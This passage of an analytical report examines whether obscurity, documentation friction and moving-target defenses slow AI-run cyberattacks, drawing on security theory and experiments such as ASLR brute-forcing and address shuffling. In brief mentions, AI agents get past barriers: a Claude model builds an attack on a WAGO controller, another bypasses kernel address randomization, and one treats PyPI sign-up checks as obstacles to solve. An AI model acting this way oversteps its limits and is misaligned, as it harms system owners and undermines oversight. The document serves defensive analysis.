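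Anyone can now reuse this workaround, because the researchers published their code and many substations follow the same standard. A manufacturer's private protocol would be harder to work around, and Keppler and colleagues caution that tests on their simulated device can't replace tests on proprietary firmware. Forescout's experiment with the WAGO controller gives some idea of the difficulty, although it also produced something an attacker could reuse on the same model.

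#### Scans and screens

Some information exists only as an image, such as a scanned wiring diagram or the display on an operator's screen. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest categories, although people found it one of the easiest. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

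More reasoning helps much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model would get all four right on four tries each. Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to the highest level tested improved this score by an average of 28.5 points on questions about following written constraints, but by only 5.7 points on reading text in images and 1.9 on counting objects. An attacker therefore can't count on getting past a bad scan by letting the same model reason for longer. By contrast, Enomoto and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gained more from long HTML when it reasoned more.

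The 73% figure is a share of the errors, and the best models made few errors. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, even though the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had gotten wrong. The models also worked without tools, whereas a real agent might enlarge part of an image or run text-recognition software on it.

Models are also improving quickly. On the visual questions, the all-correct score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers used none of these four models when writing the questions, so the gains do not come from questions designed to defeat the older versions.

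A defender would also struggle to predict which images an agent will misread. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants looked equally easy, but the models gave only 11 wrong answers across all three. An agent might be stopped by one diagram in a scanned manual and still read everything else.

### Language

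A language model can read a Spanish or Thai manual without translating it first. How well it reads one depends largely on how much text in that language it was trained on. Documentation in a widely used language should therefore be a weak obstacle, while documentation in a language with little published writing may be a stronger one. Text in a rare language also tends to use more tokens, because the software that splits text into tokens is usually built around common languages.

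The experiments described so far provide little evidence of how large this gap is. Two of the benchmarks that Belcak and colleagues used mix English and Chinese, and searching worked well on both. But Chinese is among the most widely written languages, and the combined scores do not show whether it was harder than English. A better test would give an agent the same manual in, say, Spanish and Lao, and compare its success rate and token use.

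#### Ciphers that nobody had time for

Indirect evidence comes from old ciphers, which are harder to read than long pages, odd formats or foreign languages. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, written in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The model solved it in six hours, and Church needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), he supplied only a blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal.

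The letter had stayed unsolved partly because of friction. Known methods could have solved it in weeks, but Church says historians had more important things to do, and that AI mainly adds persistence. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, says AI has solved most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

*Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) mentions another case, in which Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader of the post linked to a refutation, so the Napoleonic letter is the safer example. Schneier's explanation that AI is good at work involving a lot of searching and testing fits both cases.

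If an unreadable script in an unknown code can be deciphered in hours, an unfamiliar script or language is unlikely to protect a manual by itself. The comparison is limited, because ciphers of this kind often conceal a well-documented language such as French, and a model that knows little Lao cannot make up for that by persistence alone. The results also give no reason to doubt that modern encryption is a barrier.

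#### Knowing what the words refer to

An agent can translate a text perfectly and still not know what the local names in it refer to. For example, a technician may write in a maintenance note that "the fan above the old canteen" needs a new password, and the agent may not know which of forty controllers that means. Someone solving a cipher can tell when a solution is right because it produces readable text, but the agent can't check its guess this way, because the note would make just as much sense if the guess were wrong.

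Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to help solve them. The same shortage protects local names until an agent finds a floor plan or an equipment list that explains them.

Transcription errors are also harder to correct in exact names than in ordinary prose. The Straits Times describes an AI system trained to transcribe 14,600 pages of heavily abbreviated Latin from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame. It gets between 88% and 94% of characters right. Historians can still learn about the cathedral's daily life from the transcripts, because a reader can often work out a misspelled word from its context. A 12-character serial number has no such context, and if errors were independent, the system would copy all of it correctly only 22% to 48% of the time. Modern print is much easier to read than medieval handwriting, but a single wrong character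 could still send an agent to the wrong device.

### What an attacker can use again

Suppose a workaround costs F to develop and v to apply to each target. Over n targets, the average cost is:

F/n + v

A protocol tool that costs $500 to develop adds only $5 per target if an attacker uses it on a hundred targets. If someone else has already published the tool, F is close to zero, as it is for many ways of handling long pages. But a list of one ministry's abbreviations is little use against the next ministry, so the attacker has to pay for that knowledge each time. Friction specific to one organization may therefore last longer than friction from a common product, provided the organization's own files don't explain it.

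| Obstacle | Mechanism | Measured effect | Workaround | Reusable on the next target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The harness cuts text, accuracy falls as input grows, and tokens cost money | With full HTML instead of a short outline, GPT-5.1 gained 17.5 points and gpt-oss-20b lost 18.8 (Enomoto and colleagues) | Search, summarize, split up the reading or write a parser | Usually, though a parser may fit only one site |
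| Format | Tools cannot turn the content into text, or the model misreads it | On live substation tasks, special tools raised GPT-5.1 from 60.1% to 98.1% (Keppler and colleagues); visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers on easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | Protocol tools, a different way of reading the page or a model with better vision | Yes, for a shared standard or product; a private format needs new work |
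| Language | The model learned from little text in the language, or has never seen the local names | No direct measure for rare languages; GPT-6 Astra read a cipher from 1809 in six hours (The Straits Times) | Read the text directly, and look for internal records that explain the names | Yes for the language, rarely for local names |

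## What does security theory say about relying on obscurity?

An attacker who has developed a workaround can reuse it and share it with others. Security specialists have worried about this since the days of the telegraph, and most advise against any defense that depends on the attacker's ignorance. A minority defend obscurity within limits.

### Why a key is safer than a secret design

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for military ciphers. One was that the method should not need to be secret: "having it fall into the enemy's hands should not cause problems" (translation from Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Only the key, a short piece of information that sets the cipher for particular users, has to stay secret.

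Security theory favors secret keys over secret methods because a leaked key is easier to replace. If the enemy captures a key, the army can send out a new one the next day. If the army was relying on a secret method, it has to invent another, build new equipment and retrain every operator, and the enemy can read its messages until the army finishes. A leaked method also harms everyone who uses it, not just the people who share a particular key. Similarly, the owner of a ventilation controller can change a password in a minute, but can't change how the controller works whenever somebody figures it out.

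Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an army could keep secret how its cipher worked, as long as the cipher would still protect its messages if the enemy found out.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, his 1949 paper on the mathematics of ciphers, Claude Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know it, and replied that an attacker who is unsure which of three ciphers they face can treat the choice as part of the key. Obscurity therefore adds some secrecy, but often very little. A choice among three methods adds less to the search than one more digit in a numeric key, since a digit has ten possible values. Shannon also argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually".

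Shannon points out that a cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader. Documentation in Thai is like such a cipher. A technician needs to know the language but doesn't need a secret, so any attacker who reads Thai can read it too. The same is true of a file format that anyone with the right software can open. Shannon set aside methods that only require special equipment to undo, such as some ways of scrambling speech, and assumed that the enemy had the equipment needed to intercept and record a message. CritLayer, the published set of substation tools, is special equipment of this sort.

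### What secrecy can add

Computer security adopted the same idea under the name of open design. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on the attacker's ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and skeptical customers can check it before relying on it. They added that nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. This last point matters most for incidental friction in commercial products, because a manufacturer has to give every installer the controller's manual.

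In a footnote, Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledge a different view, common among people used to military security. These people agree that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but would still keep its design secret because this may raise "the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection". Their argument supports obscurity only as an addition to a barrier.

An agent that can read for days with little effort weakens half of this argument. It can download a published manual and study it without touching the target, so the building's owner has no chance to notice. The agent still risks detection when it has to probe the live system to learn something, provided that somebody is monitoring that system. Keeping a building's controller configuration secret may therefore still be useful, even if keeping information about the product secret no longer is.

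Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the work factor, using the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. A person who typed one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, whereas a computer that tried a million per second would need less than half a second. A manual that protects a system because people get tired of reading it has the same weakness, since its protection also depends on the attacker's limits.

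"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" warns that the work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, applies only imperfectly to computers. Attackers often can't defeat a mechanism by trying every possibility, so they look for a mistake in how it was built, and the length of that search is very hard to estimate reliably. Estimates for friction have a similar problem, because a defender might calculate the effort of reading 300 pages when the agent can find the setting it needs in a support forum.

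Saltzer and Schroeder do not count features that only prevent accidents as security if a user can deliberately bypass them, though they accept that such features can make any breach likely to be deliberate. Friction could be expected to do at most the same against a straying agent. Even that assumes the agent treats an obstacle as a reason to stop, whereas Claude Mythos 5 treated PyPI's sign-up requirements as a problem to solve.

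### The pit under the leaves

Soldiers value secrecy, while computer security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Peter Swire (2001) tried to explain why both can be right, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser who comes down the path, but anyone who survives or sees the fall will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is.

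Hiding a defense works best when the attacker has only one try, learns little from it and can't pass on what they learn. Attacks on software usually meet none of these conditions. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes of attack, eleven of which permanently disable the program. An attacker with a single copy has an 11 in 12 chance of losing it on the first try. An attacker with many copies can keep trying, losing at most eleven, and then tell everyone which route works.

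Dave Aitel took the objection further in *Security & Obscurity* (2004), an exchange on a security mailing list. He argued that an attacker would never need more than one copy of a program, because they can run it as many times as they like. Swire replied that they can't always do this, for instance when the program runs on someone else's computer and the attacker has only occasional access. An AI agent with a manual or a copy of some firmware is like Aitel's attacker, because it can make any number of attempts in private. A live controller is closer to Swire's exception. A defender can also restore the conditions of a first attack by moving the pits at random, though this inconveniences the people who have to use the path.

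Swire's 2001 draft describes one practical benefit of obscurity. Security experts told him that knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers were following instructions they did not understand and got stuck when a step failed. AI agents weaken this protection. The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied also failed, but it worked out why, which an unskilled person with a script probably could not have done.

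Swire's published article of 2004 sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarizes it. The four combinations are:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

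*Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) observes that the model uses only "high" and "low" rankings, not numbers. It therefore can't predict how long a secret will last, but it is still useful for sorting kinds of documentation. The controller's published manual belongs in the public domain, where attackers gain little from another copy. A technician's notes on one building are more like a military secret, because outsiders who read them could learn a lot about how to attack the building but are unlikely to improve its defenses. This supports keeping the notes private but gives no reason to make the public manual harder to read.

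There is some evidence that secrecy delays attackers, at least when the secret is a specific flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. It found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of an attack starting once the flaw was reported.

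### Friction also keeps out the people who would help

An obstacle that makes a product hard to study affects honest researchers too. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity*", model this as a game in which hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find, and malicious ones exploit it. The systems are either open, and free to examine, or closed, and costly. A hacker's expected gain from a system is

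zVP − k

where V is the system's value as a target, z is how strongly the hacker is motivated by such a find, P is the chance of being first to find a flaw, and k is the cost of examining the system.

Suppose that finding a flaw in a closed controller is worth an average of $2,000 to an honest researcher and $50,000 to a criminal, after allowing for the chance that someone else finds it first. If examining the controller costs $5,000, only the criminal will do it. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, an honest hacker is more likely to find a flaw first in any open system than in any closed one, while a malicious hacker is more likely to do so in the closed system. They argue that the number of hackers needed is realistic. If an average of five hackers choose a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

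The proof assumes that malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw and that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems for free. In the model, openness includes paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them, as well as clear documentation, so the result can't show how much harm a badly written manual does by itself. The result is also about products that many people might study, and honest researchers are unlikely to compete to examine one office building's ventilation settings.

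This argument against obscurity also weakens when AI makes systems cheaper to examine. If an AI agent cuts the cost of examining the controller from $5,000 to $500, the honest researcher in the example has a reason to take part again. Park and Park leave a full analysis of AI to future work, but suggest two effects in the opposite direction. Honest researchers may lose motivation if developers can't keep up with the flaws they report, and criminals may gain more if AI makes flaws cheaper to exploit. Which effect will be largest is an open question.

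### An attacker who can't think of everything

Dusko Pavlovic's *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) defends obscurity more directly. Shannon studied security against an enemy with unlimited computing power. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman assumed instead that computing power is limited, so a cipher can be safe if every attack on it takes too long to run. Modern cryptography grew out of that change, but cryptographers still assume that an attacker will find any practical attack that exists. Pavlovic objects that real attackers also have limited powers of reasoning and programming. A defender might therefore rely on an attack being very hard to think of, even if it would be easy to run.

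Pavlovic calls this difficulty logical complexity, which he describes as the number of steps needed to derive an attack from a description of the system and the attacker's initial programming knowledge. He imagines a system protecting a million dollars in which any successful attack would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP. This conjecture says, roughly, that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve, and a proof would earn a million-dollar prize. The attack might run quickly, but it would be hard to find, since the best mathematicians had already spent years looking for such a proof without success when Pavlovic was writing.

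Nobody has built a commercial system with this property, and Pavlovic leaves much of the formal theory to later work. His practical example, copy-protected DVDs, is less encouraging. The discs had to carry their own decryption key to play, so the protection depended on users not knowing where to look. In his account, such obscurity stops working from time to time, and the companies respond by adding new features or going to court.

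In the WAGO experiment, Claude needed hours to understand the main problem but only minutes more to build a working attack. In Pavlovic's terms, most of the protection was logical complexity, which Claude overcame once it understood the problem.

An AI attacker creates two difficulties for this approach. First, the defender relies on the limits of the attacker's reasoning, which a better model can extend. Second, logical complexity depends on what the attacker already knows, so a published solution can remove most of it for all attackers at once.

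Computing power also gets cheaper, but cryptographers can easily respond with longer keys. Each additional binary digit in a well-designed key doubles the number of possible keys while adding very little work for legitimate users. Defenders have no equivalent for documentation, because a longer manual burdens technicians more than it burdens an agent that can search it.

### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

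Software developers sometimes obfuscate a program to make an attack harder to work out, rewriting the code so that it does the same job but is difficult to understand. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether obfuscation could ever give the kind of guarantee that encryption gives. Their standard was a "virtual black box", meaning that someone who has the obfuscated code should learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by giving the program inputs and looking at the outputs.

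"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (Barak et al., 2001) proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals nothing more than its inputs and outputs do. The proof constructs a program that reveals a secret when its input is another program that behaves the same way. Someone who can only use the program from outside has no such input to give it, but anyone who has its code, however scrambled, can give it a copy of itself and learn the secret.

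The theorem rules out a universal obfuscator that meets this standard, but it does not mean that every program is impossible to hide, as *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) points out. It also does not rule out weaker guarantees, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which prevents an attacker who sees the obfuscated program from telling which of two equivalent programs of similar size the developer started with. *The impossibility of obfuscation with auxiliary input or a universal simulator* (2014) noted that nobody had proved this impossible in general, and *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) gave a construction. However, this guarantee does not hide a fact that every version of the program gives away.

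The theorem's proof is about specially constructed programs and gives no information about the average one, so Pavlovic goes too far in reading the theorem as confirming the experience that reverse engineering usually works. Only experiments can measure how long ordinary obfuscation, which comes with no such guarantee, will delay an AI agent. The theorem is even less relevant to a manual, which doesn't have to run and must make sense to a technician who has no key.

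### Why the Navajo code held

During the Second World War, the US Marines deliberately used the Navajo language to protect information. Cross (2023) explains in *World War II's Navajo Code Talkers, In Their Own Words* that the military needed a fast way to send secure messages before it had the technology to encrypt radio traffic. Philip Johnston, a missionary's son who had grown up on the Navajo reservation, proposed using the language. Myers writes in *Navajo Code Talkers* that Johnston was one of the few outsiders who spoke it fluently, and that the code talkers served in every Marine assault in the Pacific from 1942 to 1945. Japan's chief of intelligence admitted after the war that his side had never broken the code, according to Jevec in *Semper Fidelis, Code Talkers*.

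The recruits added to the protection of the language by building a code on top of it. For example, they used the names of birds for different kinds of aircraft. CIA's *Navajo Code Talkers and the Unbreakable Code* puts the vocabulary at 211 terms at first and 411 by the end of the war. The code talkers spelled out other words using Navajo words whose English translations began with the right letters. Mental Floss gives the example of the island of Tarawa, which became the Navajo words for turkey, ant, rabbit, ant, weasel, ant. A Navajo speaker who had not learned the code would have recognized the animals but might not have known that they named an island.

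In this example, "ant" always stands for the letter A, so a codebreaker could count the words and guess that the most frequent ones stood for common letters. The code talkers therefore used several words for each of the most common letters.

The code was easier to keep secret because the men memorized it and carried no written copies that the enemy could capture in battle. Speed also helped. In an interview quoted in USO's *How Navajo Code Talker Marines Used Their Indigenous Language*, Chester Nez, one of the original 29 code talkers, recalled sending messages in a couple of minutes that would otherwise have taken a couple of hours. Many of the messages contained bombing coordinates, which would have been of little use to an enemy who needed a week to decipher them.

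Kerckhoffs might still have been uneasy because, although the secret vocabulary worked like a key, changing it would have meant retraining hundreds of men scattered across the Pacific. The code lasted for the three years the Marines needed it, and they never had to deal with a leak.

Published documentation in a foreign language has almost none of these advantages. Its words have their ordinary meanings, and millions of people may be able to read them. An attacker can copy the text and study it for as long as they like. A description of a controller may also remain accurate while the controller is in use, so even a slow translation is valuable.

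Local names, such as "the fan above the old canteen", come closer to the Navajo code. But the code talkers memorized their vocabulary and kept it off paper, while technicians write local names in maintenance notes and on floor plans, where an intruder can find them.

### After one attacker has understood it

This suggests judging any obstacle by whether it still protects a system after one attacker has understood it and shared the result. A strong password passes this test, and the owner can replace it if it leaks. A bloated web page stops protecting its content once somebody shares a program that extracts the useful text.

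Figuring out some obstacles, such as one company's unusual login port or one ministry's abbreviations, helps an attacker only against that organization. The test therefore has to cover both the original target and the next one.

AI agents can shorten the time between the first attacker getting past an obstacle and the obstacle no longer stopping anyone. An attacker used to need enough skill to follow someone else's explanation of the workaround, but an agent can now read the explanation, adapt it to a slightly different target and save notes for the next agent. If the explanation is public, it may also become part of a later model's training data, and agents using that model might know the workaround without looking it up.

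An obstacle that fails the test can still slow an attacker down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) distinguishes a "blockade", in which the attacker can't get through all the defenses, from a "delay" strategy, in which no single defense has to hold if defenders find and remove the attacker in time. A confusing manual could contribute to such a delay if the agent has to read it during the intrusion, but not if another attacker has already published its contents. The owner of the ventilation controller should therefore choose a remote-access password assuming that every attacker already knows what is on page 212.

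## What has moving-target defense shown about obstacles that keep changing?

Moving-target defense repeatedly changes a system's addresses, layout or configuration so that what an attacker learns goes out of date. It resembles Swire's idea of moving the pits at random, and it can inconvenience legitimate users in the same way.

Suppose the owner of the ventilation controller wants to hide its remote login by moving it among the 65,536 port numbers. The owner has to decide what moves, which here is the port but could be a network address or a program's place in memory, and how often it moves, perhaps every night or after every failed connection. Technicians also need a way to learn the new number without the attacker learning it too. The new number has to be random, because if the port goes up by one each night, anyone who has watched for a few days can predict the next one.

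### Memory, instructions and addresses

The best-known moving-target defense is address space layout randomization, which *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) calls the most successful and widely deployed. A running program keeps its code and data at numbered locations in memory. Many attacks make the program jump to a particular location, so the attacker has to know its number. With randomization, the operating system shifts each large block of the program's memory by a random amount when the program starts. The program still works because the operating system fills in the new locations while loading it. An attack written for the old location jumps to the wrong place, usually crashing the program. In the usual form, the layout stays the same until the program restarts.

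Instruction-set randomization protects against an attacker who injects code into a running program. In one version, software scrambles the program's code as it loads by combining each byte with a random byte. Just before an instruction runs, the software applies the same random bytes again to restore it. The attacker's code was never scrambled, so this second step turns it into nonsense. The random bytes are a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the attacker may know the whole method and still not have them.

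Network address shuffling hides machines from attackers who scan a network for targets. In *FRVM* (Sharma, Kim and colleagues, 2018), each server keeps a permanent address that outsiders never see, and a central controller gives every service on the server a random temporary address. When a user's computer looks up the server by name, the controller intercepts the reply and inserts the current temporary address. The network switch nearest the server translates it back to the permanent one. The controller draws new addresses after a set interval. Addresses from an earlier scan are then useless, but a user can look up the name again. An attacker who knows the name could presumably do the same, unless something checks who is asking.

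### Why movement barely slows a guesser

Suppose the login is equally likely to be at any of N ports, and the attacker can only guess. If the port never changes, the attacker tries each number once. The right number is as likely to come first as last, so the average number of attempts is

(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

If the owner draws a new random port after every attempt, the attacker can no longer rule anything out, and each guess succeeds with probability 1/N. Call the average number of attempts A. The attacker always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − 1/N, ends up back at the beginning:

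A = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × A, which gives A = N

With 65,536 ports, the attacker needs 32,768.5 attempts on average if the port is fixed and 65,536 if it moves after every attempt. Moving more often than that adds nothing, so movement can at most double the work of pure guessing.

The owner could get the same benefit by doubling the number of possible positions once and keeping the secret fixed. Finding a fixed secret among 131,072 possible positions takes an average of 65,536.5 attempts. Constant movement therefore gives the same benefit as making a fixed secret one binary digit, or bit, longer.

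Moving a target removes the attacker's guarantee of success. Trying all 65,536 ports always finds a fixed port, but if the port moves after every attempt, the same number of attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63%, where N is the number of ports. Sharma and colleagues derive this figure for their shuffled addresses and conclude that even a scan of the whole address range misses 37% of the hosts. However, an attacker who makes three times as many attempts succeeds about 95% of the time.

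Some of their other results look stronger than they are. They calculate that an attacker with time to scan only 10% of the addresses finds a shuffled host 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% on a static network, so nearly all of that protection comes from the attacker's lack of time. The fivefold reduction they report for a network of five servers appears to come from their formulas, which count all five servers on the static network but only one on the shuffled network.

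Shuffling is even less useful when there are many targets. *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (2014) used probability models, simulations and recorded traffic to conclude that shuffling is acceptable when a large address space contains only a few vulnerable systems, but that it burdens legitimate users. The counting argument helps explain why the number of vulnerable systems matters. If v of N addresses belong to vulnerable machines, an attacker finds one after an average of (N + 1)/(v + 1) attempts when the addresses are fixed and N/v when they change after every attempt. With one vulnerable machine among 65,536 addresses, shuffling doubles the average number of attempts. With ten, it raises the average from about 5,958 to 6,554, an increase of only 10%.

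A defender can do better against an attacker who searches in a predictable order. *LLM* (2026) describes a defense that uses an LSTM, an older type of neural network, to learn from past malicious scans and choose new addresses accordingly. Despite the paper's title, the defense does not involve language models. On a small test network with eight hosts and 256 addresses, it clearly beat two other shuffling methods against an attacker who mixed several scanning strategies, but it only matched one of them against an attacker who chose targets at random. An attacker can therefore remove much of the advantage by scanning in random order.

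### Sixteen bits in 216 seconds

Guessing was a practical way to defeat address space layout randomization on the 32-bit computers that most people used in the early 2000s. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked an Apache web server running on Linux with PaX, the first implementation of the technique. They had added a known type of flaw to Apache because the current version had none they could use. To exploit it, they had to guess which of 65,536 positions PaX had chosen for one block of memory.

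A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. The connection hung when a guess was right, so the attacker knew the search was over. The attack took 216 seconds on average over ten trials, ranging from 29 to 810. If Apache had drawn a new layout after every guess, the attack would have averaged a little over seven minutes at the same guessing rate.

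Adding more possible positions would have helped far more. Shacham and colleagues estimated that a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits without major changes to how it managed memory. The attack would then have taken about 16 times as long, or just under an hour. They expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available, and guessing those would take about 115 years on average at the speed of their attack. Since 64-bit computers are now standard, pure guessing is a much smaller threat wherever the software uses the available space. However, Evans and colleagues mention a version of Mac OS X that randomized the location of shared libraries but not of the program's own code.

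A larger range of possible addresses gives no protection if the program reveals the ones in use. PaX shifted each block of memory as a whole, so an attacker who learned one address in a block could work out all the others. Some flaws make a program return more of its memory than it should, including addresses. Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw of this general kind to get past the address randomization of an operating system's core.

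Changing a system's layout helps more against leaks than against guessing, because a leaked location is useless once the layout has changed. Shacham and colleagues accept this, though they see little value in frequent changes against an attacker who is guessing. Networks also benefit from movement mainly after a leak. Under IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, one local network usually has about 18 quintillion possible addresses, far too many to scan. *MT6D A Moving Target IPv6 Defense* still recommends rotating them, because an attacker who has found an address can use it only until the next rotation.

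### Knowledge that expires between steps

Evans and colleagues compared a secret that changes during an attack with one that stays fixed, for five strategies an attacker might use:

| Attacker's strategy | Benefit of changing the secret repeatedly |
|---|---|
| Use an attack that doesn't depend on anything the defender randomized | None |
| Get the program to apply its own randomization to the attack | None |
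| Guess the secret, or make guesses that cover many positions at once | At most doubles the expected time |
| Obtain the secret from a leak, then attack | Helps if the change comes between the leak and the attack, which requires very frequent changes |
| Learn the secret one piece at a time | Possibly large |

The last case works like a lock with four dials, each with 256 settings. If the lock gives no sign until all four are right, an attacker may have to try all of the roughly 4.3 billion combinations. But if each dial clicks at the right setting, the attacker can solve them one at a time, in 514 attempts on average and at most 1,024. Some forms of instruction-set randomization had this weakness, because an attacker could tell from the server's behavior when part of the key was right.

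If the defender redraws the key before the attacker has found every piece, all the progress is lost. The model that Evans and colleagues use gives roughly these averages for the four-dial case:

| Defender redraws the key | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Never | 514 |
| Every 100 attempts | 110,000 |
| Every 25 attempts | 8.5 million |
| Every 4 attempts | 17 billion |

Moving the target only doubles a pure guesser's work, because a guesser has no partial progress to lose. For an attacker who builds on partial progress, it can multiply the work by thousands or millions, but only if the target changes quickly. Evans and colleagues consider a change every 50 or 100 attempts too slow to be effective, and at the speed of the Apache attack, 110,000 attempts would take only about 12 minutes.

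They also report that their group could change the keys for instruction-set randomization every tenth of a second while slowing programs by an average of 14%. At the Apache attack's speed, an attacker could make about 15 attempts in that interval. An attack that took three or four seconds against a fixed key would then take more than three and a half days.

A defender can also prevent the attacker from finding each secret separately. When a program uses both address and instruction randomization, an attacker who injects code and gets either secret wrong may see only a crash, without learning which one was wrong, so the number of possibilities multiplies. But a scanner can find the controller's hidden port before guessing its password, so hiding the port adds at most 65,536 attempts to the search instead of multiplying it.

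### Failed attempts that somebody notices

Three and a half days of failed attempts should give a defender time to react, since most would crash the server. Shacham and colleagues doubted that software that detects crashes would help much. Their attack took 216 seconds, too little time for an administrator to diagnose the problem. Shutting the server down automatically would let anyone who could trigger a crash take the site offline, and they cite an estimate that Amazon lost about $180,000 per hour of downtime in 2000. Blocking the source of the requests would fail against an attacker who controlled thousands of computers.

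An attacker can also stay just below the threshold for an alarm, for example by making nine attempts a minute when the software reacts to ten crashes a minute. But this weakens their objection, because the alarm then slows the attacker down even if it never goes off. At nine attempts a minute, searching 65,536 positions would take about two and a half days on average, and searching 40 bits would be hopeless. Two and a half days is also long enough for a person to investigate, provided that somebody responds to the repeated crashes.

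### A race against the clock

How often a defense has to move depends on how quickly the attacker can use what they learn. Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026), in *MTD-Playground*, put this race into a formula. If the defender makes a change every T seconds and the attacker needs t seconds to scan the network and act on the results, the probability that the information is still valid is

(T − t) / T

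or zero if t is longer than T. For an attacker who needs 8 seconds, the probability is 20% with a change every 10 seconds and 73% with a change every 30 seconds. An attack that needs two such steps in a row succeeds only 4% or 54% of the time.

The researchers built a small simulated company network and randomly changed the routes between its machines. Across three types of attack, they report success rates of 4% to 20% when the routes changed every 10 seconds and 54% to 73% when they changed every 30 seconds. The lowest and highest figures match the formula, so the researchers appear to have calculated the success rates from timings instead of counting successful attacks. The formula also assumes that a new route forces the attacker to scan again, although the experiment did not change the machines' addresses.

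Even if that assumption is right, a persistent attacker gets through. Farhad and colleagues estimate the expected time for a complete attack at 43 to 63 seconds without the defense and 160 to 311 seconds with changes every 10 seconds, so the defender gains about four minutes at most. A faster attacker would reduce that gain. If the attacker needed 4 seconds per step instead of 8, the chance of completing two steps would rise from 4% to 36%.

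The defense also burdens the network it protects. With changes every 10 seconds, the average processor load on the network's controller roughly doubled, from 7.6% to 14.9%, and the delay between the outside user and the web server rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds. The researchers saw no interruptions of service in ten runs, but the network had only five machines.

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives several reasons why few organizations use moving-target defenses. The changes often have to happen within seconds, few people have the expertise to design them, and the result has to remain fast and compatible with other software. Using two mathematical models, Anderson and Mitchell found in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses* that some settings can weaken security. This could happen with an attack that always tries port 5,000. It would never succeed if the login stayed at port 6,000, but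 it would eventually succeed if the login moved at random.

### No direct test against AI agents

There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of moving-target defense against an attacker run by a language model. Farhad and colleagues used fixed attack sequences, and the attackers in *LLM* were scanners with fixed strategies. Researchers working on defenses against AI attackers have mostly studied other approaches. The survey by He and colleagues describes work on how to mislead penetration-testing agents and how to keep them within the law, but does not include moving-target defense as a separate line of work.

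Researchers usually test AI attackers on static systems that neither detect an attack nor respond to it, as Zheng and Zhu (2026) observe in *ZERO-APT*. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against an identical, deliberately vulnerable server. Keeping the server constant allowed Erdem to measure how consistent the models were, but the experiment did not test how they would respond if the server's addresses changed during a run.

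The closest evidence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), in which AI agents defended simulated networks against an AI attacker. In some tests with defenders, the attacker captured none of its targets. This suggests an AI attacker can fail when the system changes during the attack. But these defenders were reacting to an intruder, so random changes made on a schedule might achieve much less.

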